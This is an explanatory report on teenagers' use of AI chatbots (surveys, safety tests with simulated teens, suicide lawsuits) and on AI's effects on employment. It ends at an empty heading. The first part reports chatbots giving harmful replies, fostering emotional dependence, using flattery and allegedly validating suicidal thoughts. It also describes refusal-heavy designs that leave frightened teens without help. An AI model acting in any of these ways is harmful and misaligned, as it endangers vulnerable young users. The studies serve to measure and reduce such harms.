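Most trials of companionship and dependence have recruited adults, but chatbots are also popular with young people. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used them, or about 13 million teenagers. *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction* (Gallagher, 2025) describes a survey of the same age group by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families. The broadcaster OPB reported in October 2026 on a later Common Sense survey that included younger children. The widest survey, by Gallup, covered more than 16,000 people in 16 countries. Gault (2026) describes it in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

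| Survey | Ages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States | 13 to 17 | 64% use chatbots |
| Common Sense Media, United States | 13 to 17 | 72% have used an AI companion at least once, about a third of all teenagers for social interaction or relationships |
| Common Sense Media, United States | 9 to 12 | Nearly half have used a chatbot or companion |
| Gallup, 16 countries | 15 to 22 | 68% have asked AI for advice and 33% have used it as a companion |

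The 72% figure comes from a summary by CHC, a children's mental health organisation in California, and is higher than Pew's figure for chatbots of every kind. Common Sense counted anyone who had tried a companion even once, and teenagers may disagree about what counts as a companion. Gallup's 33% covers mostly adult ages, so it is not a figure for children.

Use also varies by country. About 20% of Gallup's respondents in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

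### Whether minors are easier to influence

Research on peer pressure gives some reason to think that younger teenagers are easier for chatbots to influence. In 2007 the psychologists Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan published questionnaire results from more than 3,600 people aged 10 to 30. Resistance to peer influence rose steadily between 14 and 18 but changed little before 14 or after 18. According to The Independent, Common Sense found that 13- and 14-year-olds were also significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.

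Many mental illnesses begin in adolescence. One review found that just under half of mental health problems start before 18, though *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which cites it, says that most emerge in adolescence. A chatbot with many teenage users will therefore talk to many people in the early stages of an illness, including some who have told nobody else.

But none of these findings measures how much a chatbot can change a teenager's mind. A teenager who gives in to friends may not be swayed by a chatbot. A direct test would have the same model argue with 14-year-olds and adults about harmless topics, and compare how much each group's opinions changed.

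### Tests with invented teenagers

Researchers can't ethically expose real children to dangerous replies, so they pose as teenagers or have an AI model play one. In 2025 a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), invented three 13-year-olds: one with depression, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about alcohol and drugs. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the group wrote 20 prompts for each character and sent each one to ChatGPT 20 times. It judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

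Those replies came from only 60 different prompts, all on dangerous subjects. The 53% shows that a child who asked such questions could get a harmful answer without much difficulty, but not how often an ordinary teenager gets one.

Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, tested ten therapy and companion bots with three fictional teenagers who proposed harmful or unwise ideas. The bots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases (32%). This was a small convenience sample of bots, but the test detected chatbots encouraging bad decisions that break no obvious rule, a danger that a list of forbidden questions would miss.

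The largest of these tests, *SAFE-Teen*, came out in November 2026. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the researchers expanded them into 983 versions that varied the teenager's behavior, such as whether they accepted or declined help. An AI model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. Another model scored the resulting 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria.

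The researchers tested each chatbot with and without a teen-aware prompt, an instruction stating that the user was 13 to 17 and telling the chatbot to prioritise safety and avoid encouraging dependence. The prompt helped a great deal with some problems and not at all with others:

| Criterion | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
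| Keeping romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Refusing to help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

Even the improvement on dependence was partial. Most of the replies that had failed that criterion now "partly met" it, so the share of replies that fully met it rose only from about 4% to about 18%.

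The totals also make a typical conversation look worse than it was. Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions of that scenario. If a chatbot had an independent 6% chance of failing in each of nine versions, it would fail at least once 43% of the time. In the conversations used to compare teenagers' responses to an offer of help, chatbots without the prompt failed 20% of the time when the teenager accepted and 24% when the teenager declined. A failure can also be an omission, such as not asking a follow-up question.

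When the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures on substance misuse and on diagnosing mental illness each rose by about 12 percentage points without the prompt. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and by 1.6 points with it. This is worrying because a teenager who is hiding something from adults is likely both to push back and to turn down help.

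Some chatbots mentioned a danger in their written reasoning and then did little about it. Their replies failed 66% of the time when they missed the risk in their reasoning, 58% when they noted it but didn't plan every step the criterion called for, and 14% when they planned every step. Usually the model had skipped a step because the teenager had already refused help.

The scoring model may have wrongly marked some replies as failures. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied. Its agreement score was 0.66 on the 58 judgements about how good the reply was, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Clinicians found the simulated teenagers realistic, but no adolescents checked them.

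The results of *SAFE-Teen* and the CCDH test are also hard to generalise because the researchers mostly reached the models through the connection that software developers use. This bypassed any age checks, filters or parental controls in the consumer apps. Real teenagers may get safer replies, at least if the app knows their age.

### What changed after companies updated their models

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, says that retests using simulated conversations with young people show chatbots have become significantly better at responding to explicit statements about suicide. They still have trouble with hints and gradual disclosures, which fits the *SAFE-Teen* results.

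A newer model isn't always safer. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that CCDH gave the same 120 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o, and counted 63 harmful replies from the new model and 52 from the old one. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement. In *SAFE-Teen*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than the older Gemini 3.6 Flash without the teen-aware prompt, but better with it. An update can therefore make a model better at following safety instructions while making its default behaviour worse.

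Companies could also improve their scores by having chatbots refuse more often, which may not help the child. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts judge chatbots, criticises benchmarks that treat refusal as the safe answer. A refusal may leave a frightened teenager without help, and a polite answer that seems harmless may still harm a particular child.

### Loneliness, learning and other outcomes

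There is much less evidence about what happens to young people after they use chatbots. Gallup found that those who used AI as a friend reported being lonelier. AI companionship may make young people lonelier, lonely young people may seek it out, or something else, such as having no adult to confide in, may cause both.

Gallup's researchers say their data can't show which explanation is right. A common cause is plausible, because young people in the survey without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no friends, online or in person. If the lack of such an adult drives the loneliness, a good youth worker might help a lot, while taking away the chatbot would do little.

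The survey suggests that most young people who use AI companions also have strong in-person friendships. About 93% of respondents had at least one such friendship, and 33% used AI companions. Even if everyone in the other 7% used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a strong in-person friendship. Gault also reports Gallup's finding that online friendships tended to complement in-person ones. These findings don't rule out harm to the small group who have a chatbot and nobody else.

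Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether mental health problems or dependence on AI came first. In a study published in 2024, Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Mental health problems in the first survey predicted dependence on AI in the second, but dependence did not predict later problems. This supports the view that troubled teenagers turn to AI. However, the study predates today's chatbots and could have missed a harm that takes years to develop.

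The main randomised evidence on loneliness comes from adults. Zhao and colleagues had adults give up AI assistants for two weeks and found a drop in loneliness that was still detectable two weeks after they resumed. This result may not carry over to teenagers, who see classmates every day and use AI for different things. A school could run a similar trial by randomly choosing which classes take a break from chatbots first, as long as pupils who rely on a chatbot for support had someone else to talk to.

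Young people also report benefits. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* draws on a survey of nearly 3,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. They used chatbots mainly for learning, and most said AI helped them understand material more deeply, although a substantial share felt less creative when using it. These self-reports are weaker evidence of learning than test scores would be.

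Mock and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice. In a 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 93% of those who had sought such advice found it helpful. This is encouraging, especially for teenagers who can't get an appointment or are afraid to tell a parent, but adults also rate flattering chatbots highly, so these ratings are weak evidence that the advice was good. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues found that chatbots gave both supportive and potentially problematic answers about eating and body image.

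### Deaths of minors and the court cases

The most serious claims are about teenagers who died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Most public information about these cases comes from the families' lawyers, and courts have tested little of it.

| Case | What the family alleges | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Sewell Setzer III, 14) | A Character.AI chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship | Settlement announced in January 2026 |
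| *Raine v. OpenAI* (Adam Raine, 16) | ChatGPT fostered dependence, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family | Pending in San Francisco |
| *Lacey v. OpenAI* (Amaurie Lacey, 17) | OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate safety testing | Pending in San Francisco |
| *Habib v. OpenAI* (Mathias Habib, 15) | ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts | Filed in San Francisco in October 2026 |

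Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that a federal court in Florida dismissed the case after the parties agreed to settle. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, but it could not immediately obtain the terms. Because Garcia's case was settled, no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

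The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, in what their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), describe as the first wrongful death suit against the company. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a post on the day of the filing about safeguards it hoped to improve. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said it had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The family's and OpenAI's accounts could both be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still deepen someone's despair in later messages.

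In the most recent case, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Mathias Habib began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot began acting as a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Full transcripts would show who introduced these ideas and how the chatbot replied as his condition worsened.

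A California court began coordinating such cases in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths, including those of two minors, among the eight cases in the original motion. The number of suits reached about two dozen by July (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026) and 33 by December. This growth doesn't show that deaths rose, because publicity and earlier settlements also encourage families to sue, and many of the plaintiffs are adults.

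One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless, so a ruling on this point would decide how much the families have to prove about OpenAI's conduct. The families say ChatGPT's emotional intimacy is a design defect, while OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which strict product liability would not cover.

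Heavy chatbot use before a death does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed. If 1,000 teenagers in a country died by suicide in a year, and they had used chatbots at the same rate as Pew's respondents, about 640 of them would have been chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect. The transcripts are stronger evidence because they can show a model encouraging someone or failing to respond to a clear warning. To estimate how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, researchers would need to compare the records of teenagers who died with those of similar teenagers who did not.

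### The comparison with social media

Researchers have argued for years about whether social media harms teenagers on average. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that this analysis had mixed social media with television and other screens. When they analysed social media separately, they found clearly stronger links to poor mental health, especially among girls.

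Both sides were mostly working with correlations, which are open to the same three explanations as Gallup's loneliness figures. Research on chatbots could easily have the same problem. "Screen time" turned out to be too broad a category, and "chatbot use" probably is too, since it covers both a teenager revising for a chemistry exam and one confiding in a chatbot that plays the role of a boyfriend.

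Self-reports are not a reliable guide to what relieves loneliness. Six in ten young people in the Gallup survey often or always scrolled through online content when lonely, and those who did rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with friends in person. Yet in the same survey, strong in-person friendships were linked to less loneliness, while the quality of online-only friendships showed no comparable link.

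Chatbots could be easier to study than social media in some ways. A chatbot writes its own replies, so a company can change how it responds to distress and compare the results, whereas much of the harm on social media comes from what other users post. Chatbot conversations also leave a full record. But those records are private and belong to companies that now face lawsuits, which gives the companies a reason not to share them.

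Courts and governments are acting while researchers still disagree. TikTok and Snap settled a case over social media addiction in January 2026, just before the trial (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026). Meta reached a settlement with American states in August. Two months later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those against Meta. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded promises of safety, using flattery to build dependence and collecting children's data without proper consent. They can pursue the claims about false promises and data without showing that chatbots make the average teenager worse off.

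## How AI could raise or lower employment

AI could cause unemployment without anyone misusing it, if employers find that it does some work more cheaply than people do. But machines have been taking over work for more than two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment, so a useful theory has to explain why automation sometimes destroys jobs and sometimes adds them.

Many economists use the task model, which Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. It treats an occupation as a set of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payments and explains the accounts to clients. If AI enters the invoices, a bookkeeping firm needs fewer hours of work per client. But the service also becomes cheaper, so the firm may attract more clients and need more hours of work on the other tasks. New technology can also create tasks that nobody did before.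 *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives the work of app developers, data scientists and drone pilots as examples.

New tasks don't always keep pace with automation. In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster automation, weaker creation of new tasks and slower growth in productivity.

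### When cheaper output means fewer jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, shows that the effect on an industry's employment depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. If customers buy a quantity *D*(*p*) at price *p*, and an hour of labour produces *A* units, the industry needs

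*L* = *D*(*p*) / *A* hours of labour.

Suppose AI cuts the hours needed per unit by 20%, and the price also falls by 20%. If the elasticity is *ε*, sales are multiplied by 0.8^(−*ε*) and employment by

0.8 × 0.8^(−*ε*) = 0.8^(1−*ε*).

| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −20% |
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | None |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

Employment therefore falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

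The calculation assumes that wages and customers' incomes stay the same, that labour is the only cost, and that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. If the price fell by only 10%, because labour was half the cost or firms kept half the saving, an elasticity of 1.5 would no longer be enough to prevent job losses. Sales would rise by 17%, and employment would fall by 6%. The calculation also covers only one industry. People who lose their jobs may find work in another, and customers who pay less for one thing can spend more on others.

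Elasticities also change over time. By Bessen's rough estimate, the elasticity of demand for American cotton cloth fell from 2.1 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. During the nineteenth century, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew. Eventually most people had all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts raised sales only slightly. The main branch of the industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of the later losses.

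Software may still be in the growth phase. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) estimates that output per American developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, while total software output grew by 9.3%. The number of developers therefore rose, reaching a record 2.5 million in February 2026. This doesn't prove that demand is elastic, because companies may have wanted more software for reasons other than price, such as the boom in AI investment.

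Other kinds of office work may have less room to grow. Cheaper legal memos and consulting presentations might meet a large unmet demand, or fewer people might produce about the same number (Fortune, 2026). The article notes that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the wider accounting industry grew.

### From faster coding to finished software

The 20% in the example is a saving on the finished product. Many productivity studies instead measure a single task, and a large gain on one task can produce only a small gain on the finished product. Software development offers some of the best evidence because developers' tools record each stage of the work.

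*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The target was based on accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

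AI may not have caused all of that increase. When the researchers compared output before and after the developers began using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

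The extra code created more work for the people who review it. Code changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. Humans reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure could miss defects that take longer to appear.

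The company's total number of code changes rose 3.1-fold while output per developer doubled, which implies that it had roughly 50% more active developers than before. This is consistent with elastic demand, although a growing company might have hired even more people without AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further towards the customer. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The gains shrank at each stage:

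| What the researchers counted | Output with all the AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The release then takes

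0.6 + 0.4 / 2.8 = 0.74

of the original time, so a developer can finish about 35% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only 67%.

Whether output is measured in commits or releases makes a large difference to estimates of job losses. If developers work the same hours and produce 30% more releases, the time per release falls by 23%. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same assumptions as before, employment would fall by 12%. Someone who mistook the 180% rise in commits for a rise in finished software would predict a fall of 40%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same mistake would exaggerate the growth in jobs.

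The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because each release may now contain more. But the researchers also found little sign that people were using more software. More new apps were released in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps during their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

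Human bottlenecks may also ease as AI takes over more stages of work. The company that He and colleagues studied overcame its shortage of reviewers partly by automating reviews. Both studies also predate the models released since the summer of 2026.

### If AI could do nearly every task

The elasticity formula becomes misleading when automation is almost complete. If AI cut the hours per unit by 95% and prices fell by the same percentage, an elasticity of 1.5 would mean that customers bought 89 times as much and employment rose 4.5-fold. Few products have that much unmet demand. If AI did the whole job, the hours per unit would be zero, and no increase in sales would create work for people.

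Complete automation of an occupation has been rare. Bessen looked at 271 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace many more occupations entirely.

People who lose work to a machine have usually been able to move to tasks that machines can't do, including new ones. This would be harder if AI could learn each new task as soon as it appeared. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. People may still have jobs in this economy, because computing power is limited at any moment and has other uses. But nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. If a computer could do an hour of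 a translator's work for $8, a translator could earn at most $8 an hour.

In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than they were before such AI existed, but they no longer grow with the economy. Workers' share of total income therefore shrinks towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of computing power. This result describes the long run, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would be out of work along the way.

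Workers could also be worse off without losing their jobs, a harm that employment figures don't measure. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) simulates a small economy with fourteen human workers. In one scenario, AI enters the market and all fourteen keep working, but specialists' wages fall by 30% and coordinators' by 46%.

### What exposure scores measure

Researchers estimate each occupation's exposure to AI to work out which ones AI might affect most. One approach is to rate what AI could do, as Eloundou and colleagues (2023) did for the tasks in each American occupation. They gave a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could help a worker do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

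The other approach uses records of what people do with AI. In March 2026, Anthropic combined Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with data from its Economic Index, which tracks the use of Claude. A task counts only if a model could speed it up and people often use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, while those they do together with Claude get half. According to the ratings, AI could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but the usage measure covers only 33%.

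The two measures can also rank occupations differently. Imagine a medical secretary who spends 90% of her time on tasks that AI could speed up, and a programmer who spends 80%. The ratings put the secretary first. But if privacy rules and old software keep AI out of most of her work, her usage score might be only 10%. If the programmer uses AI for the whole 80%, handing over half of it and sharing the other half with the model, his score is

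40% + 40% / 2 = 60%.

A real example is authorising repeat prescriptions, which Eloundou and colleagues gave the top rating but which Anthropic had never seen Claude do.

The ratings reflect models from early 2023, so they may miss some tasks that AI can now do easily. Anthropic's records omit what people do with other companies' models, and they change as the mix of Claude's users changes. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude's website in the three months to February 2026.

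Neither score predicts job losses. A high score could mean that AI will replace people in an occupation or that it will make them more productive, and neither score accounts for how much demand would rise if AI lowered prices. Software developers score highly, yet their numbers have grown. Some economists argue that an occupation may lose workers only once AI can do all of its tasks, because until then people can concentrate on the remaining ones.

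As a warning about predicting job losses, Anthropic cites a prominent study that judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had kept growing. Anthropic also found that the American government forecast lower growth from 2024 to 2034 for occupations with higher observed exposure, by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure. This is weak support for the exposure measure because, as Anthropic notes, past government forecasts have been little better than extending existing trends.

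### Why beginners might be hit first

Even if total employment holds up, AI could make it harder to start a career. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that young workers in exposed occupations had fallen behind their peers. They suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach in a classroom, than tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience. A new accountant and a chatbot can both explain the tax rules, but an experienced accountant may also know which client tends to hide bad news.

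Beginners also do much of the work that is easiest to hand over to AI. According to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University, junior jobs often involve routine research, analysis and writing that AI can now largely do. Senior colleagues usually check this work already, and can check a model's work in the same way.

However, AI could make beginners more valuable by helping them catch up with experienced workers. Earlier studies of writing and customer support found that less experienced workers gained the most. The evidence from programming is mixed. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in which beginners used AI most but experienced developers got the productivity gains. He and colleagues found similar gains among junior and senior engineers.

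Beginners are also vulnerable because not hiring is the easiest way for a firm to shrink. The firm avoids redundancy payments and keeps the people who know its business. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and normally hires new graduates to replace the ten who leave each year. If AI means it needs only 95 people, it can hire five graduates that year instead of ten. This cuts its workforce by 5% but its graduate openings by 50%.

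High interest rates or a recession can also make firms hire fewer graduates, so a sharp fall in graduate hiring doesn't by itself show that AI is reducing it. Whatever the cause, firms that stop training beginners may later run short of experienced staff. Each firm still has a reason to cut back on training, because it can hope to recruit people its rivals have trained.

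## What employment records show so far

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is reducing employment comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP's anonymised records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They kept only firms that were in the data throughout, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP would not look like a change in employment. They divided occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

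Employment records show no economy-wide loss of jobs so far. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in some occupations than in others. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had grown by 10% in the exposed occupations too, it would now be 1.10 times its 2022 level there, instead of 0.89 times:

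0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81.

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. This is not a 19% fall, since nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations. That growth also made up for most of the losses. The exposed occupations had 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022, so the overall change was

0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% = −2%.

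Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among the young, the gap has widened from 15% in July 2025.

The gap came from changes in hiring, not from more dismissals. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. An age group can shrink quickly without any dismissals because people grow out of it. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, and firms hire 25 new 22-year-olds each year as 25 others turn 26. If firms cut that intake to 20 and fire nobody, the occupation will have 80 workers in this age group after four years.

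The losses occurred mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation above average on this measure than in average ones. The relationship was weaker among older workers. There was no clear decline in occupations where people mostly work together with Claude.

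Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, tracked people by what they had studied and found a larger effect on pay. Among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The two findings are compatible, because a graduate who works in a shop instead of becoming an analyst earns less without lowering analysts' salaries.

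### Rival explanations

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies were about to stop the rapid hiring of the pandemic years, remote work had become common, and many young people had missed months of normal schooling. Any of these could have hurt the job prospects of young office workers.

To test some of these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for other differences between them. This comparison uses firms with records going back to 2018, so its results differ slightly from the 19% gap:

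| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed fifth minus least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 points |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote job adverts and degrees together | −8.0 points |

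Interest rates seem to explain very little of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to rates include construction work, which has low exposure to AI, and the gap kept growing after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity is based on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

A slump in technology hiring can't account for the whole gap either. Excluding computer occupations barely changed the result, and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the newer evidence on degrees strengthens the case for AI's role, but still counts the correction in technology hiring as part of the explanation.

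The pandemic affected AI-exposed occupations well beyond technology. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. This relative employment then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, when a return to normal should already have ended. But the boom shows that employment in the two groups can diverge widely for reasons unrelated to AI.

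Remote work might hurt beginners because they learn less when their colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, and the link remained. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and defined junior workers by their role, whereas the payroll study defined them by age.

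The most serious challenge to the payroll study comes from differences in workers' education. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap to 9.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19.5 to 1.3. In a second sample of firms, which starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, and it is no longer statistically significant.

If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. However, employment of young workers also weakened in exposed occupations where fewer than 30% of people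 have a degree, which a problem specific to graduates wouldn't explain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new version, they also acknowledge that one of their checks has become less reliable. The check compares jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects all jobs in the firm equally. Its results still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on how the analysis is set up.

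Earlier versions of the study used that within-firm method for their main estimate, which was 13% in the data to July 2025. The current 19% comes from the simpler method, which gave 15% at the time, so comparing 13% with 19% overstates how fast the gap has grown.

### Whether the gap exists beyond ADP's customers

The payroll sample is huge, but it overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and people in occupations exposed to AI. If young people who would once have joined a large company now work for start-ups outside the sample, the records will show a fall in employment that hasn't happened in the country as a whole.

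The American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, gives some reason to worry about this. Between 2022 and 2024, it showed a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, with an interval from −5.5 to 1.1, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data.

Nearly all of this disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show exposed young workers 7 points behind and the survey shows them 25 points ahead. In professional, information and financial services, the payroll data give a gap of 23 points and the survey gives 21. The Census Bureau has changed how it weights the survey to account for migration, which may have created some of the disagreement. The evidence for a large gap is therefore much better for those services than for the whole country.

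Other American researchers have found a similar pattern among young workers. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found a link between exposure and falling employment only for younger workers. Anthropic's March 2026 study, which introduced its usage-based exposure score, found that unemployment had not risen among exposed workers, but that hiring of young people into exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%.

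Hiring can fall without raising unemployment much. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work and available to start. Atkinson and Yamco found that the decline came mainly from fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, as many students do when they graduate. Someone who stays on for a master's degree because nobody is hiring counts as neither employed nor unemployed. This is one reason unemployment could be a late indicator of harm from AI.

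### Norway, Denmark and Australia

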